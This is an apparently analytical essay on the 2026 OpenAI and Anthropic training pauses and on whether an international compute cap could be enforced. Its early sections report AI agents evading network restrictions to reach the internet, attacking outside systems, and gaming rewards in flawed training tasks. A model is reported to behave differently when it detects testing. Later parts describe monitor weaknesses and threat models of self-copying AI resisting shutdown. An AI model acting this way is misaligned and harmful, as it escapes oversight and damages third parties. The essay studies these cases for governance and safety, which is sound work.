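OpenAI's September halt was broader than the one that began in July. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post. On 20 September it found a gap in the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so the company stopped that run, then all other training and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

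The press gave a different impression of the cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites that summer. OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, counts 11 days from the incident on 20 September to the restart on 1 October. The company decided on the wider halt after stopping the first run, so most of its training may have stopped for less than 11 days.

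### Behaviour, not FLOP

OpenAI and Anthropic paused in response to what their models had done, except for Anthropic's November delay, which no incident prompted. In August, OpenAI also reacted to evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Neither company gave an amount of training compute as its reason for any of these decisions.

The size of a training run influenced whether OpenAI held it back. Smaller-scale training continued while OpenAI gathered evidence that the largest run would be safe. Heim and Koessler similarly want governments to use compute to identify where extra care is needed, though OpenAI began taking that care only after an attack.

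An experiment by Anthropic gives another reason to look beyond compute. Its researchers further trained one of their models on 80 flawed tasks, in which a model could score highly by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic chose the flawed tasks deliberately and another model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice. But it suggests that fixing training tasks can remove a cause of attacks that a compute limit would leave in place.

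Anthropic had begun making such repairs before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents happened.

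### Did the repairs hold?

OpenAI's summer repairs improved detection but did not close every route to the internet. An agent found another route 23 days after the largest run restarted. Nearly eight weeks had passed between the first unauthorised internet access in May and the investigation that uncovered the Hugging Face attack. In September, a monitor caught the agent, and the known damage was a handful of questions to a chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rules allowed for the most serious alerts.

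During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own restricted environments. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that the first pause had not uncovered. The company fixed these before resuming. It says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult one.

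OpenAI has since dealt with the slow shutdown too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that must give each research task permission before the model can produce output. A monitor or staff member can withdraw permission, which stops the model within 35 seconds. If the system fails, frontier research stops until it works again. The system shortens the time between deciding to stop a model and stopping it, but much of the delay in September came from confusion about whether the run should already have stopped.

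Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that their earlier review of the July attack covered only a week of events, at OpenAI's request. In a letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models.

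The models may also have improved. In a test modelled on the July attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. But Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of both companies found some later, unreleased models harder to control, and that OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. No attack on the scale of July's seems to have become public between October and early December, but that is a short period and the companies largely control what outsiders learn. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a review that began after the July attack.

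### Competitors and the cost of stopping

There is little sign that other developers also paused training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The companies that paused also kept releasing products. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the day before it published a document mentioning its training pauses.

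Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay to the company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough calculation supports him. If each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold, a competitor that keeps going gains the equivalent of about 50% more compute in six weeks (30^(6/52) ≈ 1.5).

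Anthropic will lose less than that, because it is still doing smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. According to the article, it has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the security work is not good enough by January.

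In August, when OpenAI published details of its summer pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended pauses without a fixed length. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. This is sensible if the standard is clear and someone other than the developer can check that it has been met. Otherwise a company under commercial pressure can decide for itself that it has done enough.

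### Asking governments to set the pace

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). They asked for less than the signatories of 2023 had, wanting the means to slow down rather than an immediate stop, but many of them were building the models themselves.

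Amodei went further in September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But President Trump told reporters later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Six companies then signed the White House accord of 29 September, which has no legal force. Its main commitments concern monitoring and audits, and leave each company to decide whether to stop training.

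By November, Amodei wanted Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. The purpose is to give people time to study each model before it helps to make its successor. A rule like this would depend on what a model can do and how its developer uses it, so a company could not avoid it merely by training with less compute.

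### Safety or publicity?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The company had disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus for its stock market listing. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as safety leadership, and the price rose about 7 per cent that morning. The blogger accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

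Others suspect a longer-term commercial motive. An analysis from Fudan University, written before Amodei's September proposal, argues that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to strengthen its market position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that regulating frontier developers would let established firms write the rules and keep newcomers out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's precautions are far too weak and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages its competitors to race as well.

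The companies benefit from looking careful, but that is weak evidence about whether a pause makes anyone safer. OpenAI's September halt is the pause most likely to have improved safety, because its engineers found escape routes and closed them before training resumed. Anthropic's delay is harder to judge while only the company knows what it must achieve by January. The evaluators Amodei and Altman promised to admit could check this, if they are allowed to publish their findings.

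## Could a binding cap on training be enforced?

Governments could impose a training cap rather than leave pauses to the companies. They could probably enforce one against companies, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few suppliers make. Enforcing a cap against a determined state would be much harder, partly because some of the necessary monitoring equipment does not exist yet. The most detailed proposal also sets its cap so low that inspectors would have to track clusters of 17 chips.

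### A draft treaty

That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

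| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval before the run and monitoring during it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

Before starting a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

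To support the cap, the treaty would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered and monitored facility. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

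The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council on which each had a veto. Penalties would start with sanctions, and as a last resort members could sabotage or bomb a violator's data centres.

### Why the cap is so low

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 38 times as much compute as the cap would allow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists caps and thresholds proposed by other advocates, ranging from 10^21 FLOP in a treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil to 10^25 FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI.

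Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They consider a cap that is too high much more dangerous than one that is too low, so they chose a level at which they expected models to be harmless. They also wanted to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

That margin is small. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate they use, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year, or after about seven months at the sixfold rate. More than a year has passed since August 2025, so a treaty signed now would need a lower cap to keep the same margin.

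Older models have a separate limit because no treaty could recall the ones people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could still try to prevent large improvements to those models.

The cap also has to fit the hardware rule. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their peak speed, about two and a half times what Meta achieved. Sixteen H100s would then perform

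16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

A cluster small enough to go unregistered would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which is too slow to be a practical way of breaking the cap.

By the same reasoning, a cap of 10^26 FLOP could leave clusters of up to 1,600 H100s unregistered, and would be far easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A lower cap gives more protection against a dangerous model if everyone obeys it, but makes violations harder to detect.

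### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, mostly at two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory the chips use. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip and follow it to a registered data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which would need inspectors too.

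For chips already sold, governments would start with compulsory reporting and compare the reports with chip and server manufacturers' sales records. They could also use satellite images to find the buildings that house the chips, because 10,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, need 7 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and waste heat are visible from space. The table gives the proposed timetable, with running times at the speed assumed above.

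| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, monitoring of the black market |

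The timetable doesn't match the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. If the smallest clusters took two years to find, one with nearly 100 chips would have time to break the cap before anyone found it. Until then, the treaty would depend on the owners of small clusters choosing to obey it.

Chips could also report their location. Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, wants governments to require that new chips work only if they can securely prove where they are, with no way to turn the check off. Existing chips have no such feature. Manufacturers could add a weaker version through a software update, but owners might not install it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand tampering by a state. Sales records also don't show where smuggled chips end up, and experience with export controls suggests that hundreds of thousands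 are in China.

Developers might also spread a run over many small sites. Rahman recommends four safeguards against this: whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and a registration rule that covers a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Tracing spending through forensic accounting is sensible because the hardware for a large run is expensive however the developer arranges it. Including memory in the registration rule helps because each site needs enough memory to hold the model, or its share of it, during training.

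### Checking what the chips are doing

A register shows where chips are but not what they compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND, divide the problem into four checks:

1. The developer did what it declared.
2. What it declared was within the rules.
3. Its registered chips did no other large job.
4. It has no large unregistered clusters.

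A cheater will evade whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

The first layer is inside the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing with Anthropic in a pilot safety evaluation.

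These features could give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work, but they are not yet secure enough for rival states. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. China and the United States would also have to trust chips designed in each other's country. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

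The next two layers avoid some of this by using separate devices that both sides have examined. Network taps would record random samples of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check whether the declared job could have produced that traffic. Alternatively, sensors would measure power use to estimate how much computation the chips had done. Inspectors would then repeat random parts of the declared training on chips they trusted and compare the results. Engineers could fit both kinds of device to existing data centres, but nobody has built and tested a complete system of either kind.

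Cruder methods are available now. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. This will work less well as distributed training improves. As a last resort, a country could switch its chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but then it couldn't use them to run existing models either.

### How ready the hardware is

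*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 proposed hardware measures on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use, as is power monitoring, though only for detecting large computing sites. Identity checks on cloud customers are close to ready. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator was cooperating.

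The measures a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include meters inside the chip that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that block forbidden work. One design for a meter puts 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or half of one per cent. Finding space for them is therefore easy. The harder problems are making the circuits resistant to tampering and getting them into enough chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

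Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years once development was complete, provided that governments already knew where the chips were. Ansari also argues that the equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find traces of tampering. International nuclear inspectors work to the same standard.

This equipment suits a high cap better than a low one. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for operations that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that policing smaller operations would take more intrusive and precise methods. Their work is good evidence that states could eventually verify a cap near today's largest runs, but it doesn't show that anyone could verify a limit of 16 chips.

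### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The other three layers need no new technology. Staff could report violations, inspectors could interview them, and intelligence agencies could watch rival countries as they do now. The treaty would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Nobody knows how well this would work. It depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are to it.

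These methods would also have to enforce the treaty's most controversial rule, a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The cap would not last long without it. Suppose that 16 chips are just too few to train a dangerous model, and that better methods cut the necessary compute sixfold a year. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit to a single chip after

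t = ln 16 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years.

At the threefold rate it would take two and a half years. Inspectors would then be looking for individual computers.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could keep in touch with a group of that size and would notice if many of its members disappeared into a secret programme. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

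### Companies, small groups and states

How well an enforcement measure works depends on who is breaking the rules. A company has accounts, landlords, employees and a government that can search its premises. A small group leaves fewer traces but can afford less computing power. A state can order its own officials to ignore violations.

| Measure | Available now? | Against a company | Against a small group | Against a state |
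|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and production records | Sales records yes, factory monitoring no | Strong | Weaker, especially for smuggled chips | Useful, except for smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Yes | Strong for large sites | Little use | Strong for large sites |
| Inspections | Yes, where the law allows | Strong | Useful after a tip-off | Only if the state gives access |
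| Location checks on chips | Not on existing chips | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak until chips can resist tampering |
| Records kept by the chip | Partly, but not securely enough | Probably good enough soon | Useful if built into every chip | Needs years of development |
| Network taps and power sensors | Not as a tested system | Strong at registered sites | No use at hidden sites | Promising at registered sites |
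| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Strong | Uncertain, with few people to talk | Uncertain, with severe risks for informants |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | Rarely necessary | Limited | The main safeguard against secret sites |

A national cap on companies looks enforceable with existing tools if it is near 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, small groups are the main concern. For a treaty, the hardest problem is a state that secretly trains a model in a military or intelligence facility. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at such sites to win governments' consent, even though rivals would worry about those sites most.

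### The nuclear precedent

The treaty borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. It allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 a year. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further in some ways, letting inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks while deeply distrusting each other, so distrust alone doesn't make a cap impossible.

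Chips differ from warheads in several ways that make a cap harder to enforce:

- **Number and ownership.** START I, the 1991 treaty, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, all government property. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and companies own most such chips.
- **Ordinary uses.** Inspectors can count warheads. They would have to let chips run for permitted work and detect the forbidden work among it.
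- **Speed.** The treaty leaves chips in place, so a country that abandoned it could train at once. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three hours and 10^26 in 12 days. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and their factories could stretch the delay to a decade or more, but they did not want to lose the benefits of existing AI.
- **Copying.** A country can dismantle a warhead in front of witnesses, but nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

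Nuclear non-proliferation and a cap on training also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their standard a training cap with a similar record would be a failure.

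The draft also weakens its own surprise inspections. The executive council must approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Other countries could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear disputes. But they would then have to either live with the suspicion or punish a nuclear power, and nobody could safely bomb an American or Chinese data centre. The most credible penalty for either country is that the other would start training again.

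Nuclear test limits are a precedent for starting with a higher cap that can be verified and tightening it later. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons. A training cap could similarly start at 10^26 FLOP and come down as monitoring improved, though this would not satisfy anyone who thinks models trained with less compute are already too dangerous.

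### Would governments have to control all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the whole idea of governing AI through compute. He argues that AI is simply a form of distributed computing, his term for the whole network of connected devices, software and data. A government that tried to govern AI this way would therefore end up governing the entire network.

The best reply is that AI training depends on a small and distinctive part of the computing industry. Inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone processors, even if both come from the same factories, because AI chips have much more high-speed memory and special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. Very few individuals own 16 H100 AI chips. A government could monitor the large clusters without inspecting anyone's laptop.

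The treaty nevertheless extends well beyond AI companies. Its definitions cover every supercomputer, including those used for weather forecasts. It would control exports of nearly all modern processors to non-members, even processors not meant for AI. Barnett suggests internet providers might look for traffic that indicates distributed training, a measure close to what Mueller fears. Mueller's objection is fairly weak against a cap of 10^26 FLOP today. It is stronger against a cap of 10^24, and would become stronger still if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

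### Barnett's argument against waiting

Barnett thinks governments may soon lose the ability to enforce a cap, even if they later want one. He identifies 15 developments that could cause this and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better training methods, new kinds of AI that need little training compute, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that can spread by itself |
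| Difficult | Untracked chips, more chip factories in more countries, distributed training, failed research bans, society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Flaws in chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, unwillingness to punish violations |

Most of the reversible changes are political, while those that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical. A government that rejects inspections this year can accept them next year, but it cannot make researchers forget a better training method. Creating a dangerous model would change enforcement the most, because governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including very small ones.

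Nobody can say when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends acting early. But the same reasoning can justify acting at any time, however great the drawbacks, and some things, including the monitoring equipment, improve with delay. Still, the first steps he recommends are fairly modest. Governments would record where chips are, keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them, and pay for research on monitoring. Most of these would also help a government that only wanted to enforce a compute threshold or its export controls.

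Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could permanently prevent a particular AI ability from spreading, because chips and methods keep improving. They would instead use verification to give governments early warning of new abilities and time to prepare defences. A cap with that purpose would only have to hold for a few years.

### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China could make a cap work alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

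Under one proposal, the United States and China would work up to a treaty in stages. They would begin with joint declarations and start tracking chips, then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would they negotiate a cap and test ways of checking it. As an early step, the two countries agreed in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. They have continued to talk, but neither has accepted a limit on training, and President Trump has ruled out slowing down.

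A treaty would also require large concessions. The United States would give up its lead and let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. China would have to open its sites to American inspectors and let the treaty's technical body track every chip it made. The export controls make such cooperation harder, but they also give the United States something to offer. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could verify how China used its chips, it could replace some of its sweeping export bans with supervised sales.

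Political attitudes can change quickly after a shock. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led to relatively quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, governments might agree to a cap within months, but secure on-chip monitoring could still be more than five years away. They would have to start with sales records, slow data cables, resident inspectors and chips switched off under supervision.

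## If a cap held, would it reduce the risk?

A cap that every developer obeyed would probably prevent some disasters while it lasted, because nobody could steal, misuse or lose control of the models it stopped developers from training. Its long-term effect on the risk would depend on how people used the extra time and what happened when the cap ended. It would do little about existing models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

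### Stopping a model before it exists

The main alternative to a cap is to let a developer train a model and then decide whether it is safe to use. Barnett thinks that deciding after training may be too late. Training a large model leaves many copies, because different groups of chips hold their own copies and the developer saves snapshots along the way. Someone might take one before an inspector arrives, and the developer could do so more easily than an outside thief.

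His worst case is a future model that can operate without human help, find new computers, copy itself to them and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

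80,000 Hours raises a similar problem with rules that halt development once a model shows a dangerous ability. By then the model already exists, and the tests may not reveal how it would behave outside them. The model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less.

The July attack supports this part of the case for a cap, because the harm came from models being tested, most of it from one that OpenAI never meant to release. But a cap prevents such harm only if dangerous models need more compute than the cap allows.

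### What researchers could do with the time

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), a post in EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023), argues that a pause would damage the research it was meant to help. Researchers learn to align AI, or make it do what people intend, by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they could experiment only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. She points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she thinks was useless or misleading.

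This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A cap today would leave researchers with far more capable and more troublesome models than they had then. They could study why Astra behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how hundreds of agents came to cooperate in an attack. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid most large training runs but allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on each older model. That is nearly 30 times the compute needed to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 16 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, so researchers could run many useful experiments within that limit.

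Belrose was also optimistic because developers can inspect and adjust every number in a model. She expected training to remove secret bad intentions, since they don't help a model earn good feedback. In Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed tasks, training made a model more likely to attack other companies, which is evidence against relying on training to remove bad intentions.

Researchers still can't learn everything about future models by studying existing ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace until developers have AI that matches human abilities in all areas. It would then speed up greatly for some weeks or months, because researchers could examine the real system and use it as an assistant. Progress would stay fast for about another year before slowing. Bostrom therefore favours a policy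 of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing such AI quickly and pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

Bostrom and Barnett disagree mainly about whether a company can safely keep a dangerous model while studying it. The events of 2026 favour Barnett, since OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to trace what its agents had been doing after they first reached the internet without permission. If security improved enough, a pause of the same length would probably be more useful later, as Bostrom proposes.

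Governments could use the time too, but a short cap might not give them enough. Ansari estimated that developing secure monitoring equipment and deploying it widely would take five and a half to eight years.

### Which objections apply to which cap

The other objections depend on how long a cap lasts and which countries join. The table assumes that everyone the cap covers obeys it.

| Objection | National cap | Temporary international cap | Indefinite international cap |
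|---|---|---|---|
| Unused computing power allows a sudden jump when the cap ends | Yes, if temporary | Yes | No |
| Better methods make permitted models dangerous | Yes, if it lasts for years | Yes, if it lasts for years | Yes |
| Work moves to less careful developers abroad | Yes | No, if every capable country joins | No, if every capable country joins |
| Military programmes continue | If the cap exempts them | If the cap exempts them | If the cap exempts them |
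| Some people gain too much power | Yes | To some extent | Yes, more than with the others |
| People lose the benefits of better AI | Yes, unless other countries supply them | Yes, for a time | Yes |

### The jump when a cap ends

Compute overhang is computing power that builds up unused during a restriction and is available to developers at once when it ends. Suppose the largest possible training run would have grown fivefold a year, but governments hold it at today's size for two years. If companies keep adding chips as before, they will have 5 × 5 = 25 times as much computing power when the cap ends. The increase would be much smaller if governments also limited chip production.

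| Policy for two years | Largest run during the two years (today = 1) | Largest possible run afterwards | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Grows from 1 to 25 | 25 | None |
| Cap on training only | 1 | 25 | 25-fold |
| Cap on training, with chip production held at its current yearly amount | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6-fold |
| Cap on training, with no new chips | 1 | 1 | None |

The third case assumes that nobody retires old chips. If computing power grew fivefold over the past year, four-fifths of today's total was added in that year. Adding the same amount in each of the next two years gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 times today's total.

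Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. With gradual progress, developers can use a well-tested model to help check a slightly better one. After a jump, the new model may be too far ahead for that to work.

An overhang also reduces the time that a cap gains. With a cap on training alone, developers could start a run 25 times today's size at the end of the second year, the same day they could have started it without the cap. The cap would delay only the smaller runs before that one. If nobody made new chips either, the whole schedule would move back by two years.

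The 25-fold figure may be too high, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs. Belrose's own calculation covers only chip improvements. She assumes computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which gives a 16-fold increase in ten years but only about 1.7-fold in two. Most of the growth in the example must therefore come from buying more chips. Companies would still want many chips to run existing models, so the real increase would probably fall between 1.7-fold and 25-fold.

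A 25-fold increase would also be smaller than the roughly 100-fold increase between earlier generations of GPT, although those models were less dangerous.

Governments could raise a cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. 80,000 Hours describes a similar "speed limit", a ceiling on training compute that rises slowly. Suppose that after two years the cap rises tenfold a year while computing power keeps growing fivefold. The cap then gains on the available hardware by a factor of two each year, so it takes

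t = ln 25 / ln 2 ≈ 4.6 years

to stop holding anyone back. Belrose objects that training would still grow faster during those years than it would have without a pause, which is true in this example. She also doubts that politicians would follow a careful schedule once other countries began to catch up.

A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, expects that many other technologies would not develop a hardware overhang, because their progress is limited by research into the technology itself. Progress in AI may depend more on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 essay against pausing, Anton Leicht says there is almost no overhang now, because new methods tend to need about as much compute as the industry has. Each advance has to wait for more hardware, which gives people some time to deal with the risks, and he does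 not want to lose that time.

The best reply is to limit chips as well as training. Barnett's plan would track chip production without limiting it, so it would not solve this problem by itself. But a limit on production would also affect hospitals, banks and others that only want to run existing models.

### Progress below the cap

A training cap limits compute but not the methods that make better use of it. Without a cap, more compute and better methods together might be worth a 30-fold increase each year. With compute capped, only the sixfold gain from better methods would remain. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at

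ln 6 / ln 30 ≈ 0.53,

or slightly more than half its former speed. It might slow down further, because developers would have less large-scale experience to learn from. A cap could still gain valuable time, but models below it would become more capable every year.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would prefer narrow ones that cover only research into more capable general-purpose AI and into methods, such as distributed training, that would make the cap easier to avoid.

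Belrose doubts that anyone could separate safety research from capabilities research. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models both better behaved and more useful. She expects regulators to demand approval for safety projects that might also improve capabilities, and compares the likely delays to those the US Food and Drug Administration causes in medicine. Barnett doesn't really answer this objection, because he leaves the exact scope of the restrictions open. The problem is worse for longer caps, since a cap of a few months may not need research restrictions at all.

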